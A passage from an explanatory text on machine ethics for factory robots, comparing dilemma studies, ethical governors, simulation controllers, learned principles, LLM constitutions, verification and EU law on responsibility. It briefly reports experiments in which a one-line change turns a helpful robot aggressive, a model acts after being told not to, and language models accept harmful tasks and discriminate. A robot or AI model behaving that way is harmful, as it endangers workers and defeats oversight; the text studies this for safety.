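Critics consider trolley-style dilemmas unrealistic, and Dawtry and Callan add that it would often be unclear how a robot's choices had led to an injury. Judging by the accident records described earlier, most robots that injure people are doing routine work at the time. A dilemma also leaves out much of what matters in a factory, since its outcomes are certain and nobody can add a fence or move the bench.

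Komatsu and colleagues defend dilemmas because they force people to confront a conflict between norms. Dilemmas also simplify the situation, which is normal in experiments. If a story includes a faulty brake, a tired operator and a rushed manager, researchers can't easily tell which detail produced an answer. But the results of a simplified story are harder to apply to a real factory, where the faulty brake may matter more to people than the number of potential victims.

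They also warn against treating an answer as evidence that someone is a utilitarian or a deontologist, which is how Eich and colleagues coded their participants' answers. A participant who refuses to push the colleague may believe that killing is always wrong or may doubt that the colleague's body would stop the robot, and the coding doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

Small changes to a dilemma can be informative. In a version Scheutz and Malle used, the agent uses one person as a means of saving four, whereas in the original mine story the death is a side effect. A factory robot might use a worker as a means by getting them to hold a load while it frees somebody else, and workers could reasonably object to that more than to an accidental knock.

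Researchers can also write scenarios with lower stakes. In *Artificial Morality*, Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024) compared responses to human and artificial agents, and included dilemmas with serious but non-lethal consequences. Questions about who gets the heavy castings, or whose mistakes the robot reports, would be even closer to what workers encounter.

### A dilemma rewritten

Eich and colleagues' level 1 dilemma needs several changes before we can use it to learn what people want from a robot. In the version below, the robot makes the choice, its sensors leave it uncertain, and both options are within its control. The probabilities are invented.

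> A driverless robot is carrying a heavy load down a warehouse aisle when its main brake fails. A weaker brake is slowing it down. Five people are working at a bench at the end of the aisle. If the robot goes straight on, there is a 10% chance that it will reach the bench and seriously injure two of them. It could instead turn into a storage bay, where a barrier would stop it. Based on its camera images, there is a 12% chance that one person is in the bay, and the robot would seriously injure that person. Nobody can take control in time. What should the robot do?

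Going straight on causes 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 serious injuries on average, while turning causes 0.12. But the chance that anyone gets hurt is 10% if the robot goes straight on and 12% if it turns. Someone who wants to minimise the average number of injuries should prefer turning, and someone who wants to minimise the chance of any injury should prefer going straight on. The original dilemma can't distinguish between these aims because its outcomes are practically certain.

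Researchers could then vary the chance that someone is in the bay:

| Chance of a person in the bay | Fewest injuries on average | Lowest chance of any injury |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Turn | Turn |
| 12% | Turn | Go straight on |
| 25% | Go straight on | Go straight on |

A participant who rejects turning even at 5% must have some other reason. She may think it is wrong to steer the robot towards someone who was safe, or she may not trust the camera. The questionnaire should therefore ask for her reasons as well as her choice.

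To test Eich and colleagues' idea about closeness, researchers could write some versions in which the people at the bench hand parts to this robot every day, and others in which they never work with it. The brake failure would stay the same. In another pair of versions, the robot would choose in one and a remote operator with the same information would choose in the other. If participants gave the operator more freedom to turn, the researchers would know that better information wasn't the reason.

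The story should state the probabilities without having the robot express doubt. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* mentions an experiment in which people unfamiliar with the dilemma blamed a robot more when it expressed uncertainty.

Participants should say what the robot ought to do before they learn what happened. Researchers can then tell some of them that the robot turned into an empty bay and others that it turned into the bay and hit someone. If only the second group blames the robot for turning, that group is reacting to bad luck, which engineers can't remove by changing the robot's decision rule.

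The last question should be what the company ought to have done differently. Some participants will probably answer that nobody should have put a bench at the end of that aisle.

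## Building ethical choice into a robot and testing it

Researchers have tried many ways to make a robot choose its actions for moral reasons. This section uses one warehouse case to compare five distinct approaches: a tree of questions, a filter, a simulation, a principle learned from examples, and written rules that a language model applies.

Suppose machine C is carrying a heavy load when a worker steps out from behind a rack into the path of a driverless forklift. The rack hides her from the forklift's scanner, and the forklift will hit her in 3 seconds. Machine C's camera covers them both. It could:

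- carry on to its destination
- stop
- stop and sound its horn
- drive into the gap, where the forklift would detect it and brake

Driving into the gap takes 2 seconds, including the forklift's braking, so machine C has 1 second to choose. Turning sharply might also tip its load. These figures and the scores below for machine C's options are invented.

### A tree of questions

In a decision tree, the controller works through a series of questions, and each answer leads to another question or to an action. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a tree for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. While vacuuming, the robot checks whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal, and how big it is. If the animal is small enough to fit up the nozzle, as a ladybird is but a cat isn't, the robot stops and, if necessary, alerts its owner.

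Bendel suggests recognising a ladybird with a colour sensor for the red or yellow wings, pattern recognition for the spots and image recognition for the whole animal. He recommends combining them, because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

He also wants designers to annotate each branch with numbered reasons, covering morality as well as cost and safe operation. The notes make the robot's moral assumptions visible to programmers without changing what it does. If the manufacturer prints the notes in the manual, buyers can see these assumptions too. Someone who wants spiders spared can then tell that this robot may not suit her, because it still sucks them up.

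Bendel published the design in 2014 and proposed a student project to build a prototype in early 2017, but his paper reports no tests. He mainly argues that a simple moral machine doesn't need an ethics that everyone accepts. At home, the robot can do what its owner would do, and people with other views can buy another model. This argument is weaker in a factory, because the company chooses the robot but its workers may get hurt.

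If engineers copied Bendel's tree for machine C, the first question would be whether anything was in the robot's own path. The worker is in the forklift's path, so the answer would be no and machine C would carry on. Engineers could add questions about other vehicles, the time available and the stability of the load. But each yes-or-no question can double the number of endings, so ten questions can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Many branches would end early in practice, and the larger problem is that the tree contains only situations that somebody thought of.

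### Blocking forbidden actions

Engineers can also leave the robot's ordinary controller unchanged and check each action just before the robot performs it. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes such a check for military robots, using constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If a proposed lethal response breaks a constraint, the governor replaces it with no response. It then notifies the planning system, which can look for another plan, and warns the operator about the constraints at risk.

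Arkin and colleagues built and demonstrated a prototype. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) points out that Arkin's earlier account of the architecture included no experiments in which robots chose between several actions. He also doubts that any known governor could judge whether the harm from an attack is proportionate to its military purpose. Factory robots raise similar problems on a smaller scale. A filter can easily enforce a speed limit near people, but a rule such as "take no unreasonable risks" still requires someone to define which risks are unreasonable.

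A later version for health care monitors people's behaviour as well. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin wanted a robot to protect the dignity of people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Losing muscle control makes patients' relationships with their caregivers harder. As Nallur describes it, the robot turns its sensor data into logical statements and compares them with rules about forbidden and required behaviour. If someone yells or uses foul language, the robot intervenes. The patient's safety takes priority over the other obligations.

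Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes evaluating the system by recording a humanoid robot in simulated interventions and interviewing people aged 60 or older about the videos. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers* reports that the researchers planned to make the robot's wording less accusatory and to use physiological data to better detect people's emotions. The interviews show what older viewers thought of staged scenes, but it is harder to know whether a robot's request would calm an angry caregiver.

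In the warehouse, a filter like Arkin's could stop machine C from making a dangerous turn with a heavy load. But when the forklift is about to hit the worker, the filter would let machine C carry on, because machine C itself isn't about to hit anyone. Even if the filter made machine C stop, the forklift would still hit the worker. The health care version is more useful because engineers could add an obligation to stop and sound the horn whenever a person is in a vehicle's path.

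*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules to an assistive-care robot while it is running. The rules can include exceptions, such as one in an early draft for a user's physical discomfort. The researchers measured how much time enforcement added. Separately, academic experts in fields including logic, formal verification and software engineering assessed whether the rules were understandable, complete, correct and in line with the ethical concerns. Nurses or patients might well notice other omissions.

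*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes combining a learned estimate of risk with explicit rule checks for robot arms. This would suit a robot like machine C, whose images are rarely conclusive. However, a rule that forbids high-risk movements gives little protection if the learned estimate is too low.

### Simulating the consequences

A robot could also predict and compare the results of its possible actions. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that does this with a simulation of itself and its surroundings. For each action, the simulation predicts what will happen to the robot and to a nearby person, and the controller scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In the paper's example, the robot and the person are both heading towards a hole.

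| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person first |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it would move ahead and right, because a slow collision is better for her than the fall.

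The researchers tried this with small wheeled robots called e-pucks and a virtual hole 60 cm square. One e-puck ran the simulation, while another stood in for the person and could not detect the hole. The simulation ran about 600 times faster than real time and restarted every half second, so each cycle could simulate 0.5 × 600 = 300 seconds of movement. Since each prediction covered 10 seconds, the robot could compare about 30 actions.

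With one stand-in heading for the hole, the robot diverted it every time, though the paper doesn't say how many runs there were. The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, gives the results of 33 runs:

| Stand-ins saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 complete failures, the robot had time to save one of the two stand-ins. It started towards one, switched to the other almost immediately, and arrived too late for both. The controller made a new choice every half second without accounting for the rescue it had already started. In the three double rescues, small differences in the stand-ins' movements let the robot divert one quickly and still reach the other.

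The researchers gave the robot no rule for choosing between the stand-ins, partly because they thought ethicists should write that rule. But the robot's main problem was that it kept switching, and an engineer could fix this without deciding whose rescue mattered more. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots break such ties at random and then stick to their choice. A real robot would still need to change course if the person it was heading for stepped back to safety. It could switch only when the other rescue looked better by a fixed margin.

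Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports similar results with small humanoid Nao robots. The robot intervened in all five trials with one stand-in. In three of five trials with two stand-ins, it started towards one and then switched to the other. The five successes with one stand-in are fairly weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

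In all these experiments, an external tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the e-puck's simulation ran on a laptop. The experiments therefore tested how a robot chooses an action when it already knows where everyone is. Machine C would have to work out those positions from camera images.

The robot's predictions were also simple, since it assumed that others would keep going straight unless they met an obstacle. When two robots that both used simulations approached each other, they passed smoothly in four of five runs. In the other run, each predicted that the other would go straight, and both turned into each other's way. Machine C and the forklift could also turn into each other's way if both tried to avoid the worker.

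In some experiments, the robot called out "danger!" first. If the stand-in replied that it had understood, the robot treated it as responsible for itself and didn't intervene. That would respect a worker who had seen the forklift and was about to step back, but she would have very little time to answer.

For machine C, suppose the danger to the worker is 10 if the machine carries on or just stops, 5 if it sounds the horn and 2 if it blocks the forklift. Winfield's rule would make it block the forklift. The rule would make the same choice if the horn scored 3, even if turning to block the forklift almost certainly destroyed the load, because it considers the robot's own safety only when the person is equally safe under every option. Putting people before property seems right, but a one-point difference may come from a slightly wrong estimate of the forklift's speed. The scores would also have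 to include the danger to anyone standing beside machine C, who could end up under its load.

### Turning the prediction against someone

A robot that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will harm her. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two Nao robots and two buttons, only one of which was correct. One robot stood in for a person who didn't know which button to choose. The other had the answer and could go to either button, point to either one, or do nothing.

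For each action, the controller predicted where both robots would end up. It scored each robot's position using the distance *d* in metres from the wrong button:

*q* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 on the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away from it. Let *q*ₚ be the score for the stand-in and *q*ᵣ the score for the robot itself. One line of code determined which score the robot tried to maximise:

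- With *q*ₚ, it was helpful and pointed to the correct button when the stand-in headed for the wrong one.
- With *q*ᵣ, it was competitive and went to the correct button itself, whatever the stand-in did.
- With −*q*ₚ, it was aggressive and pointed to the wrong button when the stand-in headed for the correct one.

The prediction system was the same in all three versions. In machine C, an equally small change could make the robot protect its load instead of the worker. Vanderelst and Winfield considered requiring a robot to check its ethical rules with a secure server before it could operate, but thought a determined designer or hacker would find a way around this. They concluded that preventing misuse also requires legislation.

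The result also counts against other methods, since somebody could reverse a branch of a decision tree or delete a filter's rule. But an attacker can do more with simulation, because it lets the robot find harmful actions that nobody programmed.

### Learning from cases that ethicists agree on

Winfield's robot considers only danger, but the Andersons, both machine ethicists, wanted a program that could weigh several duties. They gave it cases in which ethicists agreed on the right action, and it looked for a general principle that fitted those judgements.

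Nallur describes the Andersons' early medical program, which used the principles of biomedical ethics. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that might save his life. If he doesn't fully understand the consequences, the program gives less weight to his autonomy and advises the nurse to try again to change his mind. It also lists the reasons for its advice, and the nurse is free to ignore the advice. The Andersons built the program as a proof of concept and never tested it in a working hospital.

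They later developed GenEth, a general system for analysing ethical dilemmas, and applied it to a robot for elder care. GenEth learns ethical principles through inductive logic programming, a technique for deriving logical rules from examples. The robot turns its sensor data into yes-or-no values and uses them to score how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. It then ranks the actions using the learned principle.

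Suppose machine C scores its options from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on two duties.

| | Preventing harm | Not causing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Block the forklift | +2 | −1 |
| Stop and sound the horn | +1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −1 |

Blocking scores −1 for not causing harm because the load might fall on someone. Suppose also that the program has learned to prefer blocking only if the difference is at least 2 for preventing harm and at least −1 for not causing harm. Machine C would then sound its horn. If the worker were wearing ear protectors, the horn's score for preventing harm might fall to −2. That would raise the difference for preventing harm to 4, so machine C would block the forklift.

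The advantage is that nobody has to invent the exact trade-off between the duties, but a few judged cases may not be enough to determine it. Suppose the ethicists have judged only two similar cases, both with a difference of −1 for not causing harm. They favoured blocking when the difference for preventing harm was 3 and sounding the horn when it was 0. A threshold of 1, 2 or 3 fits both judgements. With a threshold of 1, machine C should block the forklift, but with 2 or 3 it should sound its horn. Ethicists therefore have to judge a case in between, and they may disagree about it.

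The scores can also be wrong. If its camera misses the ear protectors, machine C will apply a good principle to the wrong facts. Principles for antibiotics also don't transfer directly to forklifts, so somebody would have to collect cases from warehouses, preferably with help from people who work there.

### Giving written rules to a language model

A language model can apply rules written in ordinary words, so engineers do not have to reduce every concept to a number. With a vision-language model, which also takes images, the robot can submit a picture of the aisle to check whether a planned action would break a rule. Researchers often call a set of such rules a robot constitution.

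In March 2025, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, a benchmark for testing these judgements. They generated undesirable situations from real images and hospital injury reports, then compared models' answers with human judgements about what a robot should do. They also had models write constitutions from this material and amend the rules to allow for exceptions. The best result, using a generated constitution, was 84.3% agreement with people, higher than with human-written constitutions or with none. The researchers also demonstrated a robot rejecting actions that its constitution prohibited. A September 2025 update added video and new kinds of safety question.

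An agreement rate of 84.3% leaves 157 disagreements in every 1,000 answers. Some may be harmless, such as when the model forbids an action that people would allow. In others, the model may approve an action that injures a worker. A company would need separate figures for the two kinds of error because their consequences are so different.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt and colleagues looked for a wider range of failures. They asked several language models to make judgements a robot might need, including how to assign tasks and whom to trust. The models treated people differently according to characteristics such as nationality, religion and disability. Models also accepted some harmful tasks that the researchers proposed in open-ended language, such as taking away a person's mobility aid.

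The team first released these results in 2024, so the models are several generations old, and current ones may do much better. The tests also examined only the models' answers, and no robot carried them out. The range of the tests is still a useful guide for factories, because a robot that assigns work could pass every test about collisions and still give the worst jobs to people with foreign names.

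A robot that gives a good answer must also act on it. The experiments described earlier showed that a vision-language-action model may do a task even after researchers tell it not to. An instruction such as "never endanger a person" is therefore not enough, and engineers need a separate step that can block the movement.

Suppose machine C's constitution contains the rules "protect people even if goods get damaged" and "make no sudden movements with a heavy load". These rules conflict in the aisle, and the model would have to infer that the load matters less, unless it might fall on somebody. A model may well get this right, but if it takes 2 seconds to answer, the forklift will hit the worker anyway.

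Engineers could avoid the delay by having the model judge thousands of warehouse scenes in advance. Workers and safety staff could review its answers and turn the ones they accept into rules, which a fast controller would apply at run time without the model.

### Speed and explanations

The table compares the methods, assuming that machine C has detected both the worker and the forklift.

| Method | Likely choice in the aisle | Time to choose | Explanation | What engineers could verify formally |
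|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Carry on, unless it has a branch for other vehicles | Very short | The path through the tree and the designers' notes | Every branch |
| Filter | Avoid the risky turn; sound the horn only if a rule requires it | Short if the rules are simple | The rule that applied | The rules |
| Simulation | Block the forklift | 0.5 seconds per cycle for the e-puck, about 1 second for the Nao | The predicted outcomes, if the robot stores them | The rule for choosing |
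| Learned principle | Sound the horn, or block the forklift if she can't hear | Short once learned | The duties' scores and the principle | The principle |
| Language model | Depends on the rules, wording and model | Varies, often the longest | Written reasons that may not match the choice | A filter around the model |

Engineers should measure the time from the worker's first appearance to the start of the movement, because a short calculation doesn't help if the camera takes most of the second to detect her. An average would be misleading, because a controller that usually takes 0.3 seconds could still sometimes take 2 and be too late.

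A tree's annotations explain why the designers included a branch, but they don't show whether the sensor was right. If a simulation recorded that it predicted a collision in 3 seconds, an investigator could compare that prediction with the video. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield says that his robot can't justify its decisions afterwards. He later proposed that robots could store their simulations and turn them into spoken explanations, such as "I turned left because I didn't want to bump into you". The proposal was a thought experiment, but it is promising because the explanation would come from the same calculation as the choice.

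### Proving that a robot follows its rules

Tests cover only some situations. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property in every situation its model includes. In model checking, a program does this by searching the possible states for a violation.

In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues applied the technique to an autonomous aircraft's choices. They ranked ethical concerns by seriousness and had the aircraft's controller choose the least unethical plan available. They then used the model checker to test whether the controller always followed that ranking. In an earlier paper, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used the same approach on a simulation-based controller like the one in the e-puck experiment.

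For machine C, engineers could rank letting a person get hurt as worst, then damaging goods, then being late. They could then ask the checker to prove the following property:

*If the controller registers a person in a vehicle's path and predicts that blocking is safe and will work, it never carries on.*

The checker would consider every combination of the facts the controller registers. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, and 30 give more than a billion, before counting how the situation changes over time. Nallur reports that verifying four properties of the aircraft took four days. That may be acceptable before a robot goes into service, but it is far too slow for checking a new situation while the robot is moving.

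The property also applies only to a worker the robot "registers", so if machine C's camera misses the worker, the controller can carry on without violating it. The proof covers how the robot chooses from its data, but engineers still have to test the camera and the predictions. A model checker also cannot establish that the ranking is morally right.

Within those limits, verification is well suited to detecting reversed priorities, which Vanderelst and Winfield deliberately gave their robot. Nallur notes that a typing error could cause the same reversal in a robot like theirs. A model checker could catch this by testing whether the robot ever chooses an action when another would be better for the person. However, a designer who wanted an aggressive robot could skip the check.

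A large neural network is much harder to verify this way because its inputs are images or text, and nobody can list all the relevant ones. Engineers can instead verify a small filter that can override the network's movement commands. They would then know that the robot stays within the filter's limits if the sensor data are correct, but not whether it makes good choices within those limits.

### How much testing there has been

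*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), the largest survey here, found 49 papers describing 48 machines, a term that includes software. About a quarter used a real or simulated robot. More than half of the papers reported no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Of the rest, about half tested the system and half offered some kind of formal proof.

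The number of physical robots was smaller still. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects, the Andersons' and their own, that had produced robots with even limited moral principles. Their count is probably too strict, since Shim and Arkin had put their governor on a humanoid robot by then. Even so, only a few research groups had gone beyond software and simulation.

Neither survey lists a system tested in a factory. Almost three quarters of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues examined weren't designed for any particular setting, and the others were for medicine, home care, the military, cars or engineering ethics. Nallur compares ten implementations in detail and reports user studies for only three. Both surveys date from 2020, so they would miss any more recent factory trials. Of the newer systems described above, the governor for robot arms comes closest to factory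 work.

Researchers also lack a shared standard for success. Nallur finds that they mostly test systems on dilemmas, particularly the trolley problem. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider taking correct answers from the public, ethicists or the law instead, but the public may share a prejudice, ethicists often disagree, and the law doesn't cover most everyday questions. They add that people agree about most ordinary situations, so these problems may matter less in practice than in theory. Nearly everyone would agree that machine C should help the worker if it can do so safely, which is enough to begin writing a warehouse benchmark.

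A useful trial would put a padded dummy in the aisle and vary its position, the lighting, the load and the forklift's speed. Some runs should include two dummies, since that is where Winfield's robots failed. Others should include none, to count how often machine C blocks a forklift for no reason. To be 95% confident that machine C fails in fewer than 1% of such situations, researchers would need 299 independent runs without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

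The trial should also include a version of machine C with no moral reasoning, which radios a stop signal to any vehicle heading towards a person. If the forklift could brake in time, this would protect the worker without risking the load. Any of the five methods would have to do better than this version to justify its extra complexity.

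## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

Machine C could pass 299 test runs without a failure and still hit a worker in its first week of use. People would then have to explain the accident, compensate the worker and fix whatever went wrong. Some philosophers argue that when a robot has learned its behaviour, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. He focused mainly on machines that can change their own rules while operating, and argued that their makers and users lose the control that would make blame fair. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. According to Nyholm's summary in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), programmers can't fully predict what such a weapon will do, and a commander's orders don't fully determine it.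 The weapon can't suffer punishment, so it makes no sense to hold it responsible either.

For a factory robot, the argument looks like this:

1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for a harm only if they could predict and control the behaviour that caused it.
2. The people who build a learning robot can't fully predict or control its behaviour.
3. The people who use it can't either.
4. The robot itself can't be responsible.
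5. So when a learning robot harms someone, nobody is responsible.

None of the three machines meets the usual criteria for moral agency, so the fourth premise is safe here.

The second and third premises are false for machine A. Anyone who reads its program knows that a blocked beam starts the pick if the pallet has room. If the Goseong robot worked like this, investigators could still ask why the arm had power while a man stood within its reach.

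For machine C, both premises are true of any particular scene. But suppose tests show that it misses one in 20,000 of the people who cross its path, and that a company's robots encounter a total of 1,000 people a day. The company should expect a miss about every 20 days. It can't predict whom a robot will miss, but it knows that one will eventually miss somebody.

The first premise therefore looks too strong. Nyholm gives the example of equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. If you use it knowing that it is dangerous and unpredictable, we can sensibly hold you responsible for the harm. He thinks a responsibility gap could arise only if the unpredictability came from significant autonomy in the machine. Even that may not be enough, since a sheepdog has more autonomy than machine C and we still hold the farmer responsible for what it does.

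The argument is stronger when no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. Suppose engineers test machine C on thousands of people carrying boxes, and it later fails to detect a woman because a new floor coating reflects light onto her jacket. If everyone took proper care, it may be unfair to blame any of them. The same could happen with a crane whose cable has an undetectable flaw. Such cases are probably more common with learned controllers, though, because engineers find it harder to list the ways a network can fail.

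Even then, the company can owe the woman compensation, an explanation and a safer robot, because people can have these duties without having done anything wrong. The responsibility gap is therefore a gap in blame, and it only appears when people have taken reasonable care.

Some people will still want to see someone punished. Nyholm describes the philosopher John Danaher's worry about a "retribution gap", in which people look for a suitable culprit and there is none. He also describes a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin to hold all users of automated cars collectively responsible through a tax or compulsory insurance. They argue that a user whose car hits someone took the same risk as the other users and just had worse luck.

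A similar fund could compensate factory workers quickly. But companies take different risks, since one may keep people and robots apart while another sends people and robots down the same aisle. If both companies paid the same premium, the fund would give the second company no reason to change its layout.

### Robots under supervision

Nyholm's main reply to the responsibility gap is that most robots don't act independently. People start, supervise and manage them, so he treats a robot's actions as part of a collaboration in which humans have authority over the machine.

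He distinguishes several grades of agency. The simplest agent pursues a goal in a limited setting, like a robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules about how to pursue its goal, and another kind does so under a supervisor who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism, and defend or change its actions in response. None of the three machines can do this, so none is a responsible agent. Machine A is at most the simplest kind, machine B also follows rules, and machine C fits the supervised kind if somebody can stop it.

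Two car crashes from 2016 show how companies can describe similar collaborations differently. After one of its self-driving cars hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility. After a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said that the customer was always in control and responsible. Google promised to improve how its software predicted the behaviour of large vehicles, and Tesla promised to improve how its sensors detected moving objects in strong sunlight. Tesla's promise is hard to reconcile with its statement, because the driver couldn't have made that improvement.

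Nyholm's account is weak because supervision may be only nominal. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that accidents with automated cars will be too rare to expect users to pay enough attention to intervene. The same is true of someone who watches a dozen warehouse robots on a screen. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

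Nyholm proposes asking a set of questions about each case, and he doesn't claim that the supervisor is always to blame. His account works best over weeks and months. An operator may have no time to prevent a collision, but the manufacturer can study missed detections and retrain the network, and the employer can take the robots out of a busy aisle.

### Functional responsibility and blaming the machine

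Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü also reject the idea that a robot acts alone, but they would give the robot itself a share of the responsibility, the "functional responsibility" described earlier.

They contrast two views of responsibility. On the classical view, a responsible agent must have suitable mental states and be a fitting target for praise or blame. On the pragmatic view, which they take from the philosophers Daniel Dennett and P. F. Strawson, responsibility is a role that helps regulate behaviour. They add that we judge other people's intentions from behaviour too, and that we can inspect a computer's workings far more easily than a human mind.

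On the pragmatic view, we can call machine B's scanner responsible for detecting objects inside *d*₂ without thinking that it could feel guilty. We assign this responsibility because engineers then know what to test and repair.

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü acknowledge the worry that people will stop taking responsibility and blame the machine for everything. They reply that the people involved keep their own responsibilities. They also point out that modern safety culture looks at the whole system, whereas the classical view tends to assume that an error is one individual's fault.

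This is a good answer to the objection that their theory excuses the designers, but it is less reassuring about whom people will blame in practice. In some of the experiments described earlier, people blamed an autonomous robot in addition to the humans, but in another they usually blamed the robot instead of the worker. A manager who reads that "the robot was responsible for detecting pedestrians" may well not ask who else was responsible.

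A company could reduce this risk by naming a person next to each of the robot's tasks. For machine B, the entry might state that the scanner detects objects inside *d*₂, that a named engineer is responsible for the distance, and that a named technician is responsible for keeping the lens clean. If nobody is willing to take responsibility for a task, the company shouldn't give it to the robot. Once the entry names the responsible people, the word "task" works as well as "functional responsibility" and is harder to misread.

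### One accident, five parties

Suppose machine C is carrying a crate down an aisle when a worker steps out from behind a rack, holding a tall box that hides her face and chest. The robot hits her and breaks her leg. Its network had given "person" a score of 0.004, below the stopping threshold of 0.01. A month earlier the threshold had been 0.001, and at that setting the robot would have stopped.

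The integrator in the table is the firm that installed the robot and configured it for the site.

| Party | Controlled | Knew | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Training images, tests and the original threshold | Few test images showed people behind tall boxes, and the manual mentioned this | Added more such images, or locked the threshold |
| Integrator | The robot's settings on site | The warning in the manual, but not the near misses | Refused to raise the threshold, or tested it first |
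| Employer | The aisle layout and the request for fewer stops | Two workers had reported near misses that month | Moved the walking route, passed on the reports or had the old threshold restored |
| Operator | A stop button for 12 robots | What one of 12 small images showed for two seconds | Almost nothing in the time available |
| Robot | The selection of "carry on" | Nothing in the ordinary sense, though it held the score of 0.004 | Nothing, since it couldn't revise its own threshold |

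The employer bears the most responsibility. It asked for fewer stops, and it alone had the reports of near misses. The integrator comes next because it raised the threshold tenfold despite the warning. If a needless stop costs 20 euros, that change cut the implied cost of missing a person from about 20,000 euros to about 2,000. The designer gave an honest warning but left the setting adjustable. The operator did nothing wrong.

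These responsibilities don't have to add up to 100%. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each can be fully responsible. Likewise, the integrator can't halve its responsibility by showing that the employer asked for the change.

The table also shows how something like a responsibility gap can arise even when the robot does not learn. Suppose the integrator did not know that people used the aisle, and the employer did not know that fewer stops meant a higher threshold. Each would have lacked half of the information needed to see the danger, and could truthfully say so. But each would be responsible for failing to ask, since the employer could have asked how the integrator would reduce the stops, and the integrator could have asked who walked in the aisle.

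### What EU law will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for the design and construction of machines. It mainly places duties on manufacturers and doesn't determine who was morally at fault in an accident. The Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

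Several provisions cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution after sale.
- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
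- Where relevant, it has to tell operators in a comprehensible way what it is going to do and why.

Another rule, which also covers other machines, is relevant to the accident above. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. The European Union's definition of "operator" includes people who install or adjust a machine. If machine C's threshold was part of a safety function, the designer should probably have locked it. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to remove hazards first, then add protective measures, and then warn users about what remains, so the note in the manual would be a poor substitute for a lock.

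Two main requirements apply to records. For software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decision-making, and each item must be kept for one year. Machines generally must also keep a log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after the upload. Both records are only for showing the authorities, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the safety requirements.

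This restriction helps workers, because a manager who used the data to time them would violate it. But the provision gives an injured worker no right to see the record. If she brings a claim after 18 months, investigators may still find out which software the robot was running, but the data on the robot's decision may be gone. The Regulation also doesn't list what the decision data must contain. Since the recording requirement covers only safety functions, a robot could assign work unfairly without having to record how.

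Elsewhere in the Regulation, ergonomic principles call for manufacturers to avoid a work rate set by the machine. This partly addresses the earlier concern about people who have to keep up with a robot.

It is unclear whether machine C counts as self-evolving, because its network changes only when engineers retrain it and the Regulation doesn't define the term. In *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), the law firm Gowling WLG takes a broad view and expects any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions to need certification by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that several industry associations considered the relevant wording unresolved and asked for a delay of at least 24 months. By March 2026, the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason.

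The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay and argued that the wording was clear enough. For machine C, the associations' position seems reasonable. A cautious manufacturer would treat the machine as covered, since adding a recorder before sale is easier than justifying its absence later.

### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct duties

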